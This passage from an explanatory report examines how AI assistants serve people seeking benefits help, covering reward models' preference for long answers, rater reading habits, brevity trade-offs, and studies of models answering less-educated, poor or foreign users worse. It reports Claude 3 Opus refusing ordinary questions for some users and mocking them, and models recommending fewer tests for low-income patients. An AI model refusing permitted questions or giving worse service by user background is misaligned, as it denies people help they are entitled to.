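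People do like structure, though. In 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train these reward models, raters chose the structured answer over an unstructured one 65.5 per cent of the time. The models favoured structured versions even more often, 89.5 per cent of the time. The first Missouri reply has six headings, a table and several lists.

AI judges differ in how much they favour padded answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) scores this preference on a scale where zero means none. Three judges scored between 0.24 and 0.44, while Claude scored −0.12, a slight preference for the shorter answer. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports 419 cases in which GPT-4o, now an old model, disagreed with human raters. In 248 of them, GPT-4o chose a long answer over a concise one that people had preferred.

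Training can amplify even a weak preference. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally useful answers 55 per cent of the time. If the assistant is equally likely to give either answer at the start, the idealised training described earlier, with β at 0.1, would lead it to give the longer one about 88 per cent of the time.

Long answers are avoidable, however. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) gave 76 models 304 prompts that needed only a few words or a single line in reply. The number of characters a model typically added to the shortest sufficient answer varied about tenfold between models.

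Ordinary readers' votes also provide little evidence that people want everything explained. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, studied 1.17 million answers on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. When asked to write answers that would attract more votes, language models added evidence and step-by-step reasoning. But real answers with explicit reasoning tended to get slightly fewer votes, while those with emotional appeal or memorable phrasing tended to get more. Votes are a poor measure of good advice, though, since a funny reply can be popular even if it leaves out something the reader needs to know, such as a deadline.

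### Correcting for length

Developers have known about this problem for years, and some corrections work. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave reward models extra training examples in which the padded answer was the rejected one. This reduced the models' disagreement with human majorities about length by only 3.4 percentage points, compared with 22.8 points for vagueness. Their general quality scores hardly changed.

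Some newer reward models may already have the opposite problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how often reward models chose the correct solution to a school maths problem over an incorrect one.

| Reward model | Correct solution is short | Correct solution is long | Correct solution is long, after a length correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
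| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five reward models, did well only when the correct solution was long. After the correction it did slightly worse than guessing, so it had probably been choosing mostly by length. The other four did worse when the correct solution was long, and the correction helped them. We therefore can't assume that every current reward model prefers length, although these were maths problems and a reward model could still favour long answers to questions about benefits.

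### Reading as part of the job

Raters may tolerate long answers because reading is part of their job, while users have to find the time. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

To study how raters read, de Langis and colleagues blurred the text and recorded which words 300 raters uncovered with the mouse. On average, raters skipped about 22 words of the answer they rejected and 16 of the one they chose, mostly near the end. They earned a flat $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, so reading slowly, or reading a long answer in full, reduced their hourly pay.

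Two replies like the first Missouri one, even without the sources, would take nearly seven minutes to read, longer than the five minutes some raters get for a whole task. Those raters have to skim, and a reply with a table and a list of sources looks thorough when skimmed.

The difference between raters' and users' tasks may therefore matter more than pay. A rater only has to decide which answer seems better, while a user has to find the instruction and carry it out. An AI judge can read both answers in seconds and doesn't have to act on either.

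Researchers could ask half the raters to use each answer before choosing, for example by working out the last safe day to spend a deposit that arrived on 10 May. If these raters chose shorter answers more often than the others did, ordinary rating would be giving too little weight to ease of use.

### Asking a question instead

An assistant could avoid explaining every possibility by asking a short question, such as when the last deposit arrived. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that ordinary rating discourages this. A rater who sees only the next reply may rate a complete answer based on a guess above a question that helps only later. They did not measure whether raters mark questions down.

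They also tested a remedy in which a simulated user answered the model's question, the model replied again, and the options were compared by whether the final answer was right. If asking first and answering directly did equally well, the direct answer won, which discouraged unnecessary questions. Small models trained this way scored 4 to 5 per cent higher on a measure of correct answers than those trained on single replies. This is indirect evidence that judging one reply at a time undervalues asking users questions, but it comes from short factual questions and simulated users who never lose patience.

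An assistant also has to give a good answer after it asks a clarifying question. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (Su and Healey, 2026) found that training quickly taught models when to ask, but their final answers were right much less often, even when they had correctly chosen whether to ask. A user who answers a question and still gets bad advice has wasted time answering it.

### What a shorter answer can lose

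People can sometimes get a shorter answer just by asking for one. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), instructions to be brief cut large models' median reply from 197 tokens (words or parts of words) to 78, but cut small models' by only 15 per cent.

But shorter answers can be less accurate. The Open Data Institute announced that forcing models to be more concise had made them less accurate on questions about British government services. In the paper behind this announcement, however, Majithia and colleagues call the overall relationship between length and accuracy "indeterminate". They showed 11 models three example answers, which also demonstrated the expected style and format. Six models then made fewer claims. Five of these became less accurate, with average scores falling by between 0.006 and 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the sixth,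 ChatGPT 5.2, scored slightly higher.

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested brevity more directly by comparing neutral instructions with others such as "Answer the question briefly". On questions about facts and misinformation, 11 of 17 models did significantly worse when told to be brief, with drops of up to 20 per cent. A very short answer may leave no room to correct a false assumption. For example, someone who asks how to spend their benefits before the case closes may wrongly believe that the balance disappears that day. The Missouri reply corrects this mistake in its first sentence. *Phare* tested models from early 2025, and newer ones may handle such instructions better.

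Training can also shorten answers by removing wrong claims, with little loss of correct ones. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a method that rewards factual accuracy. In biographies written by the model, training cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

Some of the Missouri caveats could save a household money. The seven-second reply leaves out summer food benefits for children, which may be on the same card and expire after 122 days. A parent who followed that reply could lose them. The full reply includes this warning, but only after about 670 words, or nearly three minutes of reading. The rule for households in which everyone has died, which is no use to the client, comes much earlier.

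Reading everything after the "Short answer", apart from the sources, takes about three minutes, time worth about 70 cents to someone earning $15 an hour. If the warnings save one reader in 50 from losing $100, they are worth an average of $2 per reader. A long answer can therefore be worth reading, but people who stop early miss the warnings. Adding "Spend any summer food money for children within 122 days" to the short reply would lengthen the reading time by only a few seconds.

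Putting people's main concerns first is common advice. Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits* recommends plain language and a layout that does this. Guarino's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* describes a chat tool offered to people whose deposit has not arrived. Because their problem is already identified, the tool can direct them to the right website or phone number for their state.

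### Waiting and price

On the Public Benefits Bench, users would also wait a long time before they could start reading. The table shows the time and price for some of the models on Vals AI's October 2026 list. The time covers the model's work on a question over the whole conversation, including searches, but not the client's turns or the grading.

| Model | Criteria met | Price per test | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
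| Claude Opus 5 | 76.93% | $3.95 | 30 min 9 s |
| Kimi K3 | 68.20% | $0.91 | 7 min 19 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.13% | $1.89 | 12 min 48 s |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 67.59% | $0.03 | 20 min 56 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.51% | $8.85 | 1 h 1 min |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.29% | $1.01 | 3 min 21 s |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 51.83% | $0.10 | 1 min 9 s |

If Claude Opus 5 needed two replies, as in the Missouri conversation, the client would wait an average of 15 minutes for each. Vals AI considers even 13 minutes per question impractical. But it also reports that callers to state benefits offices routinely wait more than an hour. A person can do other things while a model works, though someone at a shop checkout needs a faster answer.

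A narrower tool can be much quicker. GOV.UK Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds per answer in its trials. When the Government Digital Service simulated faster replies, it found that users were more satisfied. It is considering showing the first part of an answer while the tool writes the rest, which would help most if that part contained the main instruction.

Price is a poor guide to accuracy. Claude Opus 5 costs about 130 times as much per test as MiMo V2.6 Flash and meets about nine percentage points more of the criteria. GPT-5.6 Sol is the most expensive model on the list and does slightly worse than MiMo. A charity could run 10,000 such conversations with MiMo for about $300, compared with $39,500 for Claude Opus 5. The extra accuracy could still be worth nearly $4 more per conversation if it prevented a family from losing a month's food benefits.

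Vals AI argues that the people who most need reliable help are often the least likely to have access to the best models, because most of those models require payment. That is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't measure what free users get. Vals AI ran the models through developer APIs, which charge by how much text a model reads and writes. People using a free app don't pay $3.95 per question, and the app may use a different model, fewer searches or a stricter time limit.

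The prices suggest why companies might limit free access. A $20 monthly subscription would cover only five conversations at $3.95 each. But MiMo, a cheap model, scored fairly close to the best, so free users need not get much worse answers. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to ask the same benefits questions in the free and paid versions of each app and record how accurate the answers were, how long they took, and whether people could find the next step.

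## Do assistants answer differently when a user seems poor or less educated?

In experiments, some models have answered less accurately when the user seemed less educated, and suggested fewer medical tests for patients on low incomes. The size of the effect varies greatly between models, and companies have since replaced most of the models tested.

An assistant can answer a poor patient differently without serving them worse, for example by suggesting the cheaper of two equally effective drugs. But leaving out a scan that the symptoms call for is worse service, even if it saves the patient money. One test is whether the patient would still be content with the answer after seeing what a richer person with the same symptoms was told.

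### Users who seem less educated

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), from the MIT Center for Constructive Communication, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small model Llama 3 8B. The models answered 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, all multiple choice, each preceded by a short biography of the user. Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, said he "didn't get much schoolin'". Alexei, from a Russian village, wrote in broken English. Another user was a world-renowned neuroscientist.

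In one experiment, the biographies for each country were nearly identical except for the user's education. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and questions | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, science | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, misconceptions | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
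| GPT-4, science | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, misconceptions | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, science | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, misconceptions | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

Claude did much worse only for the user who was both foreign and less educated. GPT-4's scores hardly changed, though with another set of biographies its science score fell two or three points for less educated users. Schooling doesn't explain Llama's results, because every biography lowered its science score and the more educated American fared worse than the less educated one. Personal details of any kind may have interfered with its answers.

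Claude refused 10.9 per cent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 per cent when there was no biography and 3.0 per cent for less educated Americans. It would not tell one of these foreign users when in the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, although it answered the same question for others. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44 per cent of Claude's replies to less educated users and in less than 1 per cent of those to highly educated users.

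Some of the mockery seems to come from the assistant confusing its role with the user's. Asked how to invest and be sure of beating inflation, Claude answered in broken English as if it were the villager, and said that people in "my village" did not worry about such things. Whether the assistant is mocking or confused, the user gets no help with the question. Each question had one right answer, so it would have been fair to simplify the wording for the user, but a wrong answer or a refusal served the user worse.

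The biographies were caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, and may have exaggerated the effect. They also described education, language and origin rather than income.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current models. The closest later test, *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), put one-sentence descriptions of users before factual questions. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 40.8 per cent of biomedical questions correctly for advanced readers and 31.0 per cent for basic readers. The newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 52.2 and 51.1 per cent, but it still did about five points worse for basic readers on very hard science questions. Some of the basic readers were children, so the results may not apply to adults with little schooling.

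*ConsistencyAI* (2025) is more reassuring. It compared the facts that 25 models gave different kinds of people on 15 topics, and found an average similarity of 0.86, where 1 means the answers match in meaning. But this kind of score can miss a small, costly difference, such as a wrong savings limit in an otherwise identical answer.

### How poorer people write to assistants

Few real users introduce themselves as Jimmy did, but their messages may still give clues to their background. For *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) surveyed 1,000 people in Britain and the United States and collected 6,482 prompts they had sent to chatbots. Participants placed themselves on a ten-step social ladder, which the researchers divided into lower (steps 1 to 3), middle (4 to 7) and upper (8 to 10).

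People in the upper group used chatbots more often, and more for work, writing and coding. Those in the lower group were more likely to use them for entertainment, brainstorming and general knowledge. Prompts averaged 27.0 words in the lower group, 22.3 in the middle group and 18.4 in the upper group. People in the lower group also used slightly more concrete words, and wrote "hello" and "thank you" more often.

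Bassignana and colleagues suggest that richer people need fewer words because they have larger vocabularies, but found no significant difference between the groups in the variety of words used. The groups also asked for different things, which could explain some of the difference in prompt length. A longer prompt may help if the extra words describe the user's situation. The researchers did not test whether either group received better answers.

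The differences are also too small to reliably tell which group a person belongs to. A simple program that guessed people's group from the words in their prompts scored 39 out of 100, compared with 25 for always guessing the most common group. A modern assistant could probably do better, especially after a long conversation.

A follow-up, *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models adjust to these styles. The researchers took posts from online forums about poverty, benefits and thrift, and from forums about pastimes such as golf and sailing. GPT-5 and three open models completed each post from its first 25 words.

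The models adapted only slightly to the writer's style. When the researchers stated the writer's status, all four models exaggerated the difference in word length, using shorter words than real lower-status writers and longer words than real upper-status writers. Two of the models also wrote less for lower-status writers than for upper-status ones, although real lower-status writers wrote more.

This result suggests that telling a model to write for "a low-income user" could produce a caricature. It doesn't show how assistants treat poor users, because continuing someone's post is different from answering their question.

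### The same question after a different conversation

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, came closer to ordinary use. They added each test question to the end of 8,011 real conversations from the PRISM dataset. The questions included 100 about eligibility for US benefits and 100 about what starting salary to ask for. They tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, open models that are now well behind the best.

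Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits, although the eligibility rules didn't depend on sex. They also suggested lower salaries to users who weren't white and to older users. The researchers describe the salary gaps as relatively small, at most just over $400, or about half a per cent of an $80,000 salary.

The benefits questions included the facts needed to decide eligibility, and the salary questions described the job and the person's experience, so tailoring doesn't justify giving women a different answer. Wrongly telling someone they are ineligible for a benefit could also cost their household far more than $400 if they then didn't apply.

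However, the paper's title claims more than its evidence supports. The earlier conversations differed in subject as well as style, and some users may have stated their age or ethnicity. Kearney and colleagues also counted the questions that showed a statistically significant difference between groups, and in some cases more than half did. With thousands of conversations before each question, even tiny differences can be statistically significant.

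The study can't show what happens to poor users in particular, because PRISM did not record income. PRISM did record education, but the consistent effects Kearney and colleagues emphasise are of race, gender and age.

### Stated income and medical tests

The best evidence on income comes from medicine. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, wrote 500 emergency cases with the help of an AI and gave them to nine models. Each case appeared once without a social description and 23 times with labels such as "low-income", "high-income" or "unhoused", while the medical details stayed the same. The models decided how urgent the case was, which tests to order, whether to admit the patient and whether to assess their mental health.

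Across the models, high-income patients got more advanced tests than patients without a label, and low-income patients got fewer. The largest reported increase for high-income patients came from Qwen-2-72B. It was 0.22 steps on a scale from no tests, through blood tests and X-rays, to CT or MRI scans, which is equivalent to moving 22 patients in 100 up one step. Only four of the nine models showed significant differences in testing, and the average effect across all labels was about 1 per cent or less.

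Not every sign of poverty led models to recommend less care. Several were more likely to recommend admitting homeless patients to hospital, and GPT-4o was 73 per cent more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for them. Two doctors reviewed cases in which most models had changed their recommendation about an assessment, and found no medical reason for an assessment. Extra assessments can also make care worse if they lead a doctor to look for a psychological cause of chest pain.

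The published version covered 1,000 cases and 32 backgrounds and found the same pattern for income, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the pattern remained after a correction for the large number of comparisons.

Income doesn't change which test a patient's symptoms call for, so if an assistant recommends a scan to a high-income patient but not to a low-income patient with the same symptoms, one of the answers is wrong. If the scan is needed, the low-income patient got worse advice. If it isn't, the high-income patient did, and the low-income patient avoided a bill. The differences between groups don't show which error is more common.

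Newer models still have this problem. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5's decisions varied by social label at least as much as GPT-4o's, and that GPT-5 recommended less advanced testing for several marginalised groups. The results summary gives no separate figure for income.

Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, tested six models that were new in late 2025 on two epilepsy cases. In one, a patient had a seizure despite taking medication, and the right answer was to adjust the treatment. The patient was either an investment banker from New York with a gold watch or an unemployed woman from Panama in dirty, tattered clothes. The researchers asked each model ten times, then ten more times with an added instruction to set aside irrelevant facts.

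| Model | Banker | Unemployed woman | Banker, with instruction | Unemployed woman, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70% | 0% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 20% | 70% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 | 10% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 10% | 20% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 treated the patients equally, while Gemini 3 Pro never gave the woman the right advice until the researchers added the instruction. Adjusting the treatment was right for both patients, so Gemini gave the woman worse service. But the patients also differed in sex and nationality, so wealth may not be the cause. Two cases are also too few to rank the models.

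### Affordable options and narrower choices

Many differences in advice are harder to judge than suggesting a cheaper drug or leaving out a scan. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) compared the universities that models recommended to students of different social classes. For low-class profiles, a Mistral model recommended universities that were easier to get into and afford, but their reputation score was 41 per cent lower than for high-class profiles.

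Suggesting affordable universities to a student who seems poor is useful, but leaving out the famous ones may not save the student money. Suppose a famous university charges $60,000 a year but gives a poor student $57,000 in aid, while a local one charges $12,000 and gives $4,000. The famous one would cost the student $3,000 and the local one $8,000, so an assistant that filtered by advertised price would leave out the cheaper choice.

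*Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) found that four models gave students from low-income families simpler explanations of maths and science problems, in India and the United States. In one comparison, the gap was 0.43 school grades, which few readers would notice. Income is a poor guide to who needs simpler wording, so an assistant could ask whether a student wants it, or give everyone the plain version first.

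Differences in tone may matter more for advice. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a model gave low-status users warmer but more generic and hedged advice, and gave high-status users more advice about networks and action. An AI judge rated the answers to high-status users 0.26 standard deviations more helpful. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen answer to a high-status user would be rated higher than one to a low-status user about 57 per cent of the time.

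Models can also treat poorer people better. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) asked models to choose who should receive scarce academic resources, such as a paywalled article. GPT, Gemini and Claude strongly favoured people from low-income countries, while smaller open models favoured those from richer regions. The models therefore don't all share a prejudice against the poor, and a developer has to test each kind of decision separately.

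### Possible causes

The simplest explanation for the medical results is the text the models were trained on. Omar and colleagues point out that richer patients often do get more scans, and a model trained on text about patients could learn that pattern. Text that treats people with little schooling as comic characters might also explain some of Claude's replies to Alexei.

Human feedback may also contribute. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters who know little about a subject reward answers that confirm their existing beliefs, and that models therefore learn to give less accurate answers to less educated users. This explanation fits poorly with developers' disclosures, because most raters with published backgrounds had degrees. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also suggest that feedback could teach a model to refuse rather than risk misleading someone, which seems more plausible for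 Claude.

Neither idea has direct support, because none of the studies described here gave one model the same user profiles before and after feedback training. Researchers could run that test on an open model whose developer has released both versions. If the gap between rich and poor patients were present before feedback training, the training text would be the more likely source.

Ordinary rating could also leave an existing gap in place, whoever the raters are. A rater compares two answers to the same user, so if both leave out a scan for a low-income patient, the rater can't see that the assistant would have offered one to a high-income patient. Developers can find such gaps by changing only the patient's income and comparing the answers, as Omar and colleagues did.

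Irrelevant details in the prompt can also disrupt a model's answers, whatever the user's class. In tests by Akpinar and colleagues, one model would not tell a professional swimmer who invented the hovercraft, because the question was unrelated to swimming. An instruction to answer objectively reduced the average disruption from unrelated descriptions of the user. On one set of questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy changed by 22 per cent without the instruction and by 0.3 per cent with it. The model evidently had the knowledge and failed to use it, but this doesn't show how it learned to react to the descriptions.

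### Whether to mention being poor

Users who mention a debt may get worse answers even to questions unrelated to money, but if they leave it out, they may get advice meant for someone with savings. Leaving it out also doesn't fully prevent worse answers, because an assistant can react to how someone writes. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), which concerns race and dialect rather than income, found that stating an identity made two models refuse more often, while writing in a dialect made them refuse less.

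When an assistant remembers past conversations, the influence of personal details on its answers is harder to control, because a debt that someone mentioned in March can affect a medical answer in June. In *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), small language models simulated users who learned facts from an assistant. Their accuracy was 10.5 per cent lower on average when the assistant was personalised, though the figure may be different for people.

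When a user asks which bill to pay first, the benefits of disclosure probably outweigh the risk, because the answer depends on the user's income and debts. Exact facts such as "I have $40 until Friday" are likely to be safer than labels such as "I'm poor and left school at 16", which leave the assistant to guess the details it needs.

For a medical question, a user could first ask what anyone with these symptoms should do, and mention money only when asking how to pay for it. The assistant would then recommend any scan before the user's income came up. Nobody appears to have tested this approach, and it requires an extra message from people who may have little time.

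Developers could build the same order into the assistant. It would work out the best medical option without considering the user's income, then use the income to look for a cheaper way to get that option. If it recommends something less effective because of the cost, it should name the better option and explain what the user would be giving up. A general instruction to ignore a user's finances would be a mistake, because advice about rent depends on them.
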